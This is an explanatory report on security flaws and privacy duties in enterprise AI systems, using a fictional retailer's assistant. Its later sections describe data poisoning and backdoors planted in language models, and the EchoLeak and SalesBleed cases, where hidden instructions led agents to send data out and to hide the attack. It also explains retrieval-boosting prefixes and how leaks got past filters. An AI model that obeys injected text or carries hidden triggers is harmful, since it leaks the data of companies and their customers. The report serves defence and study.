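# Security Vulnerabilities in Enterprise AI Systems and the Privacy Duties Owed to Consumers

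## Enterprise AI systems, their attackers and the people whose data they hold

An enterprise AI system consists of an AI model and the instructions, documents, databases, tools, logs and memory a company connects to it. Companies use these systems to answer customers, sort email, check invoices and screen job applications. Most of that work involves personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Computer security deals with attackers who mislead such a system, stop it or extract data from it. Privacy and consumer law sets out what the company owes the people in its records, and much of that law applies even if no one attacks the system.

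Security specialists usually describe what they protect as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means that data and software stay as their owner intended. Availability means that people who rely on a system can use it when they need it. A thief who copies a customer list violates confidentiality, and one who also changes the bank details for refunds violates integrity as well. A flood of traffic that takes the website down is an attack on availability.

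### A retailer's assistant, part by part

An imaginary retailer sells household goods online in Europe and the United States. Its assistant answers customers in a chat window, reads emailed enquiries and can query the customer database. The European Data Protection Board's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) includes a similar example, in which a seller of kitchen equipment links a chatbot to its customer records. The board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, notes on its website that external contractors wrote the report and that their views are not necessarily its own.

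Suppose a customer emails the retailer to request a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked. The email goes to a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage word by word. The retailer rents this model from a vendor whose servers run it, so the customer's name and complaint leave the retailer's network at the first step. The model may also have held personal data before the retailer used it, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

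The retailer's software places a system prompt before the email. This contains the developers' standing instructions, such as to be polite, approve refunds up to 50 euros, and pass any report of an injury to a member of staff. A system prompt doesn't need personal data, but a careless developer could paste in a manager's phone number or a database password.

The next step is document retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches the retailer's files for passages relevant to the enquiry and adds them to the model's input. The returns policy is harmless, but old support tickets contain names, addresses and occasionally a medical detail, such as a burn from an earlier kettle.

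The model can access the customer database only through ordinary software. It writes a structured request, such as one for the orders under a certain email address, and the software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. Software that carries out such requests is called a tool, and a system that acts through tools is called an agent. This tool can access contact details, purchase history, preferences and complaints. The EDPB report warns that such calls may send outside applications more personal data than the task needs if nobody filters them. For the kettle, an order number and a delivery date would probably be enough.

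By now the model's input contains the system prompt, the returns policy, the order record and the customer's words in one stretch of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this arrangement. Because instructions and data share a channel, a sentence in an email can work as a command, which is the basis of indirect prompt injection.

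After an AI assistant replies to a customer, copies of the exchange remain. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, distinguishes between working memory, which helps the agent do its job, and logs, which record what the system did. A language model on its own retains nothing from one request to the next, so developers add a short-term memory for the current exchange and often a long-term one. The long-term memory may record that a customer prefers email and has returned three items this year, which amounts to a profile even if nobody intended to build one. Logs contain prompts, queries and replies. Security staff need them to reconstruct an attack, but AEPD cautions that they can also become a means of surveillance, and that when a model serves several tasks, its logs gather data from all of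 them.

Besides the company that hosts the model, the retailer may use outside vendors for cloud storage, translation and analytics, and each receives some of the data. The employee or customer using the agent may not notice its calls to these vendors. One email about a kettle may therefore end up in the retailer's mailbox, the retailer's logs, the assistant's memory and a vendor's logs. If the customer asks for it to be deleted, someone has to know about all four copies.

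### What attackers want and what they start with

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as a filter that scores orders for fraud, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They sort attacks on each type by when they happen in the system's life and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

Three of the attacker's goals are the classic ones. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, for example with inputs that force the model to do as much computation as possible. An integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as a refund nobody is owed. In a privacy attack, the attacker wants restricted information. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, where a user gets round the restrictions on what the model will produce. A stranger who gets the retailer's assistant to write malicious code does not directly harm the retailer's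 data or its customers' data.

Most security taxonomies would call that goal "confidentiality" rather than "privacy". Vassilev and colleagues explain that their field uses "privacy" for attacks on people's data and for attacks on the secrecy of the model itself. Theft of a model's internal parameters therefore counts as a privacy compromise in that field, though a lawyer would not call it one if it exposed nobody's personal data.

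For generative systems they list four kinds of access. The examples apply them to the retailer.

| Access | What the attacker can do at the retailer | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Type into the chat window like any customer | Direct prompt injection, extraction of the system prompt |
| Resource control | Change material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page | Indirect prompt injection |
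| Training data control | Plant false product reviews that the retailer later uses for training | Data poisoning |
| Model control | Offer a doctored model for download, which the retailer then installs | Model poisoning |

The first two take almost no effort, since anyone can open the chat window or email the retailer. A company that lets an assistant read its public inbox gives every stranger with an email address some control over the model's input, and it can't withdraw that access without giving up the service.

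Attackers differ in how much they know about a system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the most capable attacker. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. The categories overlap because some attacks that researchers develop on a model with public parameters also work on closed models. An attacker can therefore practice on a public model first, and a retailer gains limited protection from keeping its choice of model secret.

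In model extraction, or model theft, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its design and parameters or to build an imitation. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated such thefts on several online machine-learning services, and Vassilev and colleagues credit them with being the first to do so. Jagielski and colleagues later showed that exact extraction is impossible and that making even a functionally equivalent copy generally takes too much computation, so a thief normally has to settle for a model that performs about as well. That may be enough, because thieves often use the copy to practise another attack in private. Limiting the number of queries and flagging suspicious ones slows thieves down, but determined attackers with money can get round both measures. If the stolen model is one that a retailer rents, the vendor bears the direct loss.

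All of these are attacks on an AI system. Attacks carried out with AI are a separate problem, and NIST distinguishes the two in its preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. If a criminal uses a language model to write a faultless German email that tricks the retailer's accountant out of her password, the target is a person, and the retailer would face that danger even if it had never bought any AI. If the criminal instead sends the email to the assistant and hides a command in it, the target is the AI system, even if the criminal wrote the command by hand. An attack can also combine the two. Ordinary break-ins remain possible as well, for instance into the server that stores the chat logs. Vassilev and colleagues leave those to conventional cybersecurity, which is reasonable for a taxonomy, although a customer whose chat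 leaks is affected either way.

### Security failures and privacy violations

When a thief copies a retailer's customer database, the retailer has a security failure and its customers lose privacy. People tend to treat the two as one thing because they often happen together.

Suppose instead that a stranger persuades the assistant to print its system prompt, which contains the retailer's refund limits but no personal data. Confidentiality has failed and a competitor may profit, but no customer's privacy has suffered. Now suppose that the retailer runs five years of support emails through a model to guess which customers are expecting a baby and advertise cots to them, without telling them or finding any legal ground for doing so. The retailer has violated its customers' privacy without any security failure, since every employee involved had permission to open the files and the encryption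 held.

AEPD distinguishes the effects of processing data from the risk of a breach, using the example of an organisation that records all of a person's communications. The recording is certain to affect that person from the start, and without a legal justification it already breaks the rules. A leak would do further harm, but it may never happen. In the EDPB report, contractors listed eight risks for their kitchen-equipment chatbot, only one of which is inadequate protection that leads to a data breach. The other seven, including unlawful reuse of data, unlimited storage and failure to honour people's rights, can all occur without an intruder. A company that asks only its security team whether the assistant is safe will therefore miss most of these risks.

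### Four laws and four parties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, to protect the data, and to let people see, correct and in some cases erase what is held on them. Article 3, which Luxembourg's regulator reproduces in CNPD's *Chapter I*, applies the GDPR to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The EU AI Act bans certain AI practices and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It also adds transparency duties, which generally apply from 2 August 2026 according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, and NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* gives the new dates as 2 December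 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives California residents the right to know what personal information a business holds on them, to correct or delete it, and to stop its sale. It applies to for-profit companies that do business in the state and exceed certain thresholds of revenue or data, and regulations under it add rules for automated decisions. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this against most US businesses. The Act does not list required security measures or privacy rights, so the FTC largely works case by case, for example against a company that promised to protect its customers' data and did not.

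The EU's AI Act and GDPR use different names for the parties. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work. Under the GDPR, according to ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions*, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's behalf. In the simplest case, the model vendor is the provider and the processor, while the retailer is the deployer and the controller. These roles determine each party's duties before a failure and strongly affect who is held responsible afterwards.

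The vendor's and retailer's roles may change. If the vendor keeps customers' chats to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. The EDPB report suggests that joint responsibility may fit many rented models better than a clear division of responsibility. If the retailer builds the assistant on someone else's model and launches it under its own brand, it may be a provider as well as a deployer.

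To determine a smaller vendor's role, the AEPD recommends picturing the same job done without AI. A travel agency that books trips for a company's employees is a processor, so a vendor that provides an AI agent to book them as a service is one too. A service that only supplies exchange rates and can't link the request to anyone has no role under data protection law. A translation service that receives the text of the kettle complaint is a processor. When a clinic's agent sends treatment data to an insurer that needs it under its own contract with the patient, the clinic and the insurer are both controllers, as they would be if a clerk had posted the form.

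## Adversarial examples and poisoned training data

Before the retailer ships a kettle, a fraud filter scores the order. The filter is a predictive model that takes numbers describing the order, such as its value and the age of the customer's account, and returns a probability of fraud. A thief with a stolen card can't change the filter, but he chooses many of the details that go into it. If he alters those details in a way that should not change the right answer but makes the model get his order wrong, he has made an adversarial example. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from.

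### How small changes add up

Formally, the attacker starts with an input x whose right answer is y and looks for the change δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here f is the model, the loss L measures how wrong its output is, and ε limits the size of the change. "Size" can mean the largest change to any one feature, or the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The limit is a stand-in for the requirement that the right answer stay the same. For example, a photo of a cat is still a photo of a cat if no pixel changes by more than a few shades.

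Suppose the filter uses 100 features, all on a comparable scale, and gives each a weight of 0.1. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of fraud to the probability of no fraud. The thief's order has log-odds of 1, so the probability of fraud is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. He now lowers every feature by 0.2. Each change lowers the log-odds by only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but all 100 together lower them by 2, to −1, which reduces the probability to 27%. If the retailer holds only orders above 50%, it will ship this one.

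The changes add up because they all push the log-odds in the same direction. If each feature had moved up or down by 0.2 at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the log-odds would typically have moved by about 0.2. A filter can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against someone who picks the direction of every change. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust neural networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), notes that such changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A real thief has less freedom than the calculation assumes. He can't make a new account old, and a cheaper order also changes the delivery charge. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods developed for images often produce impossible inputs when researchers apply them to network traffic or program files.

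In a neural network, a feature's effective weight varies from one input to the next, so the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each feature would affect the loss. The fast gradient sign method then shifts every feature once, by the full limit, in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it.

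An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights can estimate them from its answers. If the fraud filter returned its exact probability, 101 queries would be enough, one for the original order and one for each feature changed on its own. Neural networks take more work, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some need only the final decision. Even that is a lot for the thief, since every query is an order and may lose him a card. He could instead practise on a substitute model trained on similar data. Attacks that fool the substitute often fool the original too, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their classes.

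### Where the definition gets difficult

A limit on the size of the change works for photos and much less well elsewhere. Take an applicant who pads her CV with keywords because the employer uses a model to rank candidates. If she pastes in, in white letters, a list of skills she doesn't have, she is as unqualified as before and the model ranks her higher. That is an adversarial example even if she added 300 words. If she adds skills that she has and forgot to mention, the ranking becomes more accurate. If she writes a readable lie about a degree, a human recruiter would believe it too, and the remedy is to check the degree. (A hidden line that tells the model to rank her first is prompt injection.)

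Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about malicious software in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. A file that still does its damage after 1,000 bytes have changed is malware, whether or not a person would notice the changes. Nasr and colleagues still count the changed bytes as a rough measure of how hard the attack was.

An attack on a photo identity check is a clear adversarial example when it fools the model but wouldn't fool a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems identify the wearer as someone else, though a human guard would see the same face in odd glasses. A good deepfake of the account holder is a less clear case because it may fool the guard too, and the forger didn't make it by altering a genuine photo within a set limit. Vassilev and colleagues still count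 deepfakes and masks as evasion. That seems right for a security team, because the model accepts an impostor as the account holder, but a defence against small pixel changes won't stop him.

An honest customer whose orders the filter keeps holding might work out that express delivery to a new address raises the score, and have her kettle sent home by ordinary post instead. If she shifts the same features as the thief by the same amounts, her fraud probability also falls from 73% to 27%, and the arithmetic alone cannot distinguish her from the thief. But her order was never fraudulent, so the change corrected an error and is not an adversarial example. A retailer that treats every such shift as an attack will punish customers for adapting to the filter's mistakes.

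### What real attackers do

The best-documented real attacks are on face verification. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, showed images or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later said a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. There is much less public evidence of attacks on payment filters, and banks have little reason to publish their own cases. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on evading financial models, but their real-world cases concern faces, phishing pages and malware.

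Some attacks, such as wearing a wig, require no mathematics. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers typically use such simple tactics, so companies have not made defences against mathematical attacks a priority. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had returned uncertain results for some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of uncertain samples at 4,600 and add that 100 were adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

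The argument is economic. An attacker takes the cheapest route to the goal, counting the cost of labour. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Facebook's spam defence, another of the case studies, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. It also delays its decisions, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from them.

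However, this evidence could miss some attacks. A well-computed adversarial example would make the phishing detector confidently wrong, so it would never appear among the uncertain samples, and an incident database contains only what somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The view has nevertheless persisted, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders normally have neither the gradients nor a way to send queries.

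Gmail is a partial counterexample. It checks attachments in stages, and a model called Magika helps identify each file's type so that the right specialist scanner can examine it. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so Nasr and colleagues could compute gradients exactly. By changing 13 bytes, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with Google's permission they got malware samples past the whole pipeline. Google has since deployed a defence that limits a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes to a 20% success rate. Nobody is known to have used this attack outside research. Still, it shows that gradients can be the easier route when a company publishes the model it relies on, because misleading Magika takes less skill than disguising malware from the specialist scanner. Researchers have also evaded Proofpoint's email protection using a substitute model.

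### Training against attacks, and proving that they fail

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the worst change within the limit, then adjusts the model to get the altered example right. It chooses the model's parameters to minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with the maximum taken over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Brau and colleagues explain that the search finds only an approximate maximum, so training reduces a number that may be lower than the true worst case. The trained model's robustness is not guaranteed, and researchers have to estimate it by attacking the model. Many other defences appeared to work until researchers tried better attacks. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers broke 13 of them.

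*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy by comparing 186 adversarially trained image models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with small photos in ten classes, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered photos correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered photos, but part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. When only models with exactly the same design are compared, the differences are 7.9 and 14.0 points.

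Certified robustness replaces the estimate with a proof for each input. The fraud filter is simple enough to certify by hand. Its weights add up to 10, so a change of at most ε in each feature moves the log-odds by at most 10ε. The thief's order is 1 above the threshold, so any change smaller than 0.1 per feature will leave it on hold. In a neural network, the Lipschitz constant plays the role of that 10. It is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, and developers can keep it low by building the network from layers that never amplify a change. Dividing the gap between the highest score and the runner-up by the constant and a fixed factor then gives a safe radius in a single run of the model.

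Other methods give up speed or certainty. Formal verification can check a network exactly, but the computation required soon becomes impractical as networks grow. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and each decision requires running the classifier many times.

Certified accuracy is still well below what adversarial training appears to achieve. *LipNeXt* (2026), whose design scales to billions of parameters, outperforms earlier certified methods on nearly every measure in its comparison. The one exception is CIFAR-10 with changes limited to 108/255, where an older method leads with 49.0% certified accuracy and 71.6% accuracy on unaltered photos. That limit, about 0.42, applies to the straight-line length of the change across the whole photo. The certified models therefore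 score lower even against a weaker attacker, since the one in Bunzel's figures can make changes up to 1.74 long.

A certificate also guarantees only that a decision is stable. If the filter is confidently wrong about an order, Brau and colleagues point out, it will be wrong about all the similar ones too. These results are also for photographs, so they are a poor guide to the loss to expect on a table of orders. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as an insurance premium but find a model unusable at 10. Adversarial training may also weaken privacy by making it easier to tell whose records a model learned from. For most retailers, adding several independent checks on an order is probably a better first step. Nasr and colleagues had a similarly practical goal for Gmail, which was to stop the model from being the weakest link.

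### Poisoned data and backdoors

The thief who alters his order has to do it again for the next one, but if he can alter the training data, the error is built into the model. Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by its effect. An availability attack makes the model worse for everybody. In an early example, researchers added spam full of words from legitimate mail to a filter's training data, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

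A company can usually spot an availability attack because accuracy falls, but a backdoored model passes the same tests as a clean one because the tests don't contain the trigger. The attacker may not need to falsify any labels. If someone places dozens of small, honest orders that all share an odd gift message, a fraud filter that retrains on past orders could learn to treat the message as a sign of honesty. Defenders can look for outliers in the training data, try to reconstruct the trigger or inspect the finished model. Most of these methods were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and some have failed on malware classifiers.

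Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Into each set of training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish, and they ran every combination three times.

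The backdoor worked in every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. When it worked, the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

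Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Later training can undo some of the poisoning. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. But they chose those examples to counter the behaviour they had planted, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted text to a finished assistant that misbehaves.

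In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, kept the later stages clean and tested the resulting agents, which run commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. But this took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500 documents the rate was 1.4%, though that result came from a single run with a different kind of trigger, which reached only 20% even with the full 500,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour, and harder ones may need far more.

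*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in comments on public web pages would reach a model's training data. It found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes feasible.

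Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that praised one brand over its rival. In their largest model, poisoning at the 0.1% rate raised the preference for that brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Their smaller models kept more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite. A hidden rule with a specific trigger may persist better than a general opinion because ordinary training examples seldom contradict the rule.

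*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented incident in which someone planted a dormant rule in AI agents and later triggered it to cause widespread destruction, although it did find laboratory demonstrations of the separate steps.

### A company that trains on its customers' messages

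Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its rented model on 100,000 past support exchanges. If the results of Souly and colleagues apply here, fewer than a hundred malicious exchanges might be enough to poison the model, and adding honest ones would not weaken the attack. One person could send that many emails in an afternoon. Spot checks would not help much, because if 90 exchanges are poisoned and staff read a random 1% of the total, there is a 40% chance that they see none of the poisoned ones.

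The experiments, however, gave the attacker more power than a customer normally has. Souly and colleagues wrote each poisoned example in full, including the answer that the model learned to give, whereas a customer writes only the question and an employee of the retailer writes the reply. To teach the assistant to approve refunds after a certain phrase, the attacker would have to get employees to approve dozens of refunds in emails that contain it, which is itself fraud and leaves a trail. The danger is greater if customers supply the text that the model learns to produce, as with product reviews or answers in a help forum. It is also greater if the retailer trains on the assistant's own replies whenever customers rate them as helpful, because an attacker can submit those ratings.

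The planted behaviours were also simpler than theft. The models produced gibberish, changed language or complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and none had access to a customer database. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker would want a refund assistant to comply with requests it should refuse.

The retailer can reduce the risk cheaply by recording where each training example came from, limiting how many come from one account, and using only replies that its own staff wrote or checked. It can also train on its most trusted data last. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on many clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. These steps don't protect against poisoned text in the data the vendor used to build the original model. The retailer can't inspect that data,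 so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them.

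## Prompt injection

An attacker carries out a prompt injection by putting an instruction in text that a model reads and getting the model to follow it. A stranger could do this to the retailer's assistant by writing the instruction in an email. The attack can work as soon as the assistant reads the email, whereas poisoning a model requires access to its training data and a long wait.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types a message meant to override the developers' instructions. Perez and Ribeiro described two versions in 2022: goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which makes the model print its hidden instructions. An indirect prompt injection is placed in material that the model reads for someone other than the attacker, such as an email, a web page or a CV with a line of white text. The victim is then the user or the company,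 who may never see the instruction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this form in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also calls the indirect form "agent hijacking".

Jailbreaking has a different aim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. A jailbreaker wants something the model should refuse everyone, such as malicious code, while an injected instruction is often one that would be fine coming from the right person. For example, the retailer's manager may tell the assistant to email her a list of last week's orders. A stranger can send the same request in identical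 words, but without the authority to make it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't help much against prompt injection. People don't use the terms consistently, though. Reddy and Gujral count "DAN", a role-play that got ChatGPT past its content filters, as a prompt injection, but under OpenAI's definition it is a jailbreak.

The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a careless programmer may build each query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change the query and, for instance, retrieve every customer's record. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

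Nobody has an equivalent cure for prompt injection. As Reddy and Gujral point out, natural language has no fixed format that software could check an input against. For example, a customer might write, "Please send the replacement to my sister's address." This sentence is data because it comes from outside, but it is also an instruction that the assistant may have good reason to follow. A model that had to ignore every instruction in an email would be useless for answering email.

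### One stream of text

The system prompt, the retrieved documents and the email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each part begins. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages and to treat retrieved documents as information rather than instructions. But the markers are also tokens, processed in the same way as the rest, and a token from any source can influence the words that follow.

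An operating system can stop one program from reading another's memory, however cleverly the program is written. A language model has no such barrier between the retailer's words and the stranger's, only a learned tendency to ignore commands that appear in the wrong place. Learned behaviour can fail on unusual inputs, as the fraud filter's does. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model never to obey anything between them. That makes the source of the text clearer to the model, but the tags and the warning are more text in the same input, so they don't create a barrier.

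In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier states that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader objected that the paper behind this claim dealt with jailbreaks, and that a model with a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair, since the lack of an enforced boundary in current models doesn't prove that no model could have one. But companies have to choose among the models on sale now, which lack that boundary.

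### Two leaks that researchers found first

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let a single outside email make Copilot leak internal data. The attacker's email read like an ordinary business request to a colleague. When an employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve both that email and internal documents, the model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically requested the image, sending the details to the attacker's server.

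Security specialists call such an attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. It does require someone to use Copilot. The email also contained an instruction for the model not to mention it. The victim would have noticed a broken image at most.

The attack got past all three of Microsoft's defences. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but the email passed as normal correspondence. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The chat window could load images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from elsewhere on request. Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, before Aim Security published the flaw on 11 June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting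 data from a production system. That claim may be too strong, since *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 demonstrations on production systems.

SalesBleed is a set of flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that attackers could exploit through a public enquiry form. Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce, and the form adds a stranger's entries directly to those records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how researchers at Zenity Labs put hidden instructions in the form. When an Agentforce agent later processed the record in its normal work, it followed the instructions and looked up company names, deal sizes and other account data. It then sent the data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses, which bypassed Salesforce's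 filter on outgoing links. Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. The researchers chose to request company names and deal sizes, but the same query tool can usually access contacts as well.

Both leaks required that an outsider could get text to the model, that the model had access to private data, and that there was some way to send that data out. The retailer's assistant meets all three conditions in its normal work because it reads a public inbox, queries the customer database and answers by email. An attacker wouldn't need a trick with images, since the reply goes to whoever wrote in. How much could leak that way depends on what the database tool lets the assistant look up, and limits on this kind of access are the main system-level defence.

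Attackers need a way to send data out only if they want to steal it. If an injected instruction gets the assistant to approve a refund or change a delivery address, the damage happens inside the retailer's own systems. Closing the route that data leaves by also leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. Salesforce stopped the leak by closing the gap in its link filter. Microsoft reportedly went a little further by letting customers exclude outside email from Copilot's input in some settings, though Copilot may then miss relevant information.

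Researchers found both flaws, and neither account reports a theft by criminals. However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. The tools show that criminals expect to profit from the attacks, but not how often the attacks succeed. The shortage of known victims is also weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for ransomware, where the attacker demands a ransom. A company that saw one broken image in a chat window would be unlikely to suspect a leak or consider whether it had to report one.

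### Getting the text retrieved

EchoLeak depended on Copilot retrieving one email out of everything the employee could open. Most experiments skip this step and simply place the malicious text in the model's input. The chance that an attack succeeds is really a product:

P(success) = P(the system retrieves the text) × P(the model follows it, once retrieved).

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the first factor. A typical retrieval system uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. The system scores each document by the cosine similarity between its vector v and the question's vector u, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and passes the highest-scoring documents to the language model. Chang and colleagues mostly looked at the top five. On 11 standard document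 collections, ordinary malicious text never appeared in the results for natural questions, because legitimate documents always matched better.

They then added a short prefix solely to raise the score. A program found it by generating random candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and generating more like those. The program needed no access to the other documents or the embedding model's internals. With prefixes as short as ten tokens, the malicious text appeared in the results almost every time across eight embedding models. Finding a prefix cost as little as $0.21 per question.

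In a full test with several cooperating agents, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic. A single planted email got OpenAI's GPT-4o to send out SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to servers, in more than 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, so that rate is weak evidence about current models. The retrieval result should stay relevant longer because it doesn't depend on the language model.

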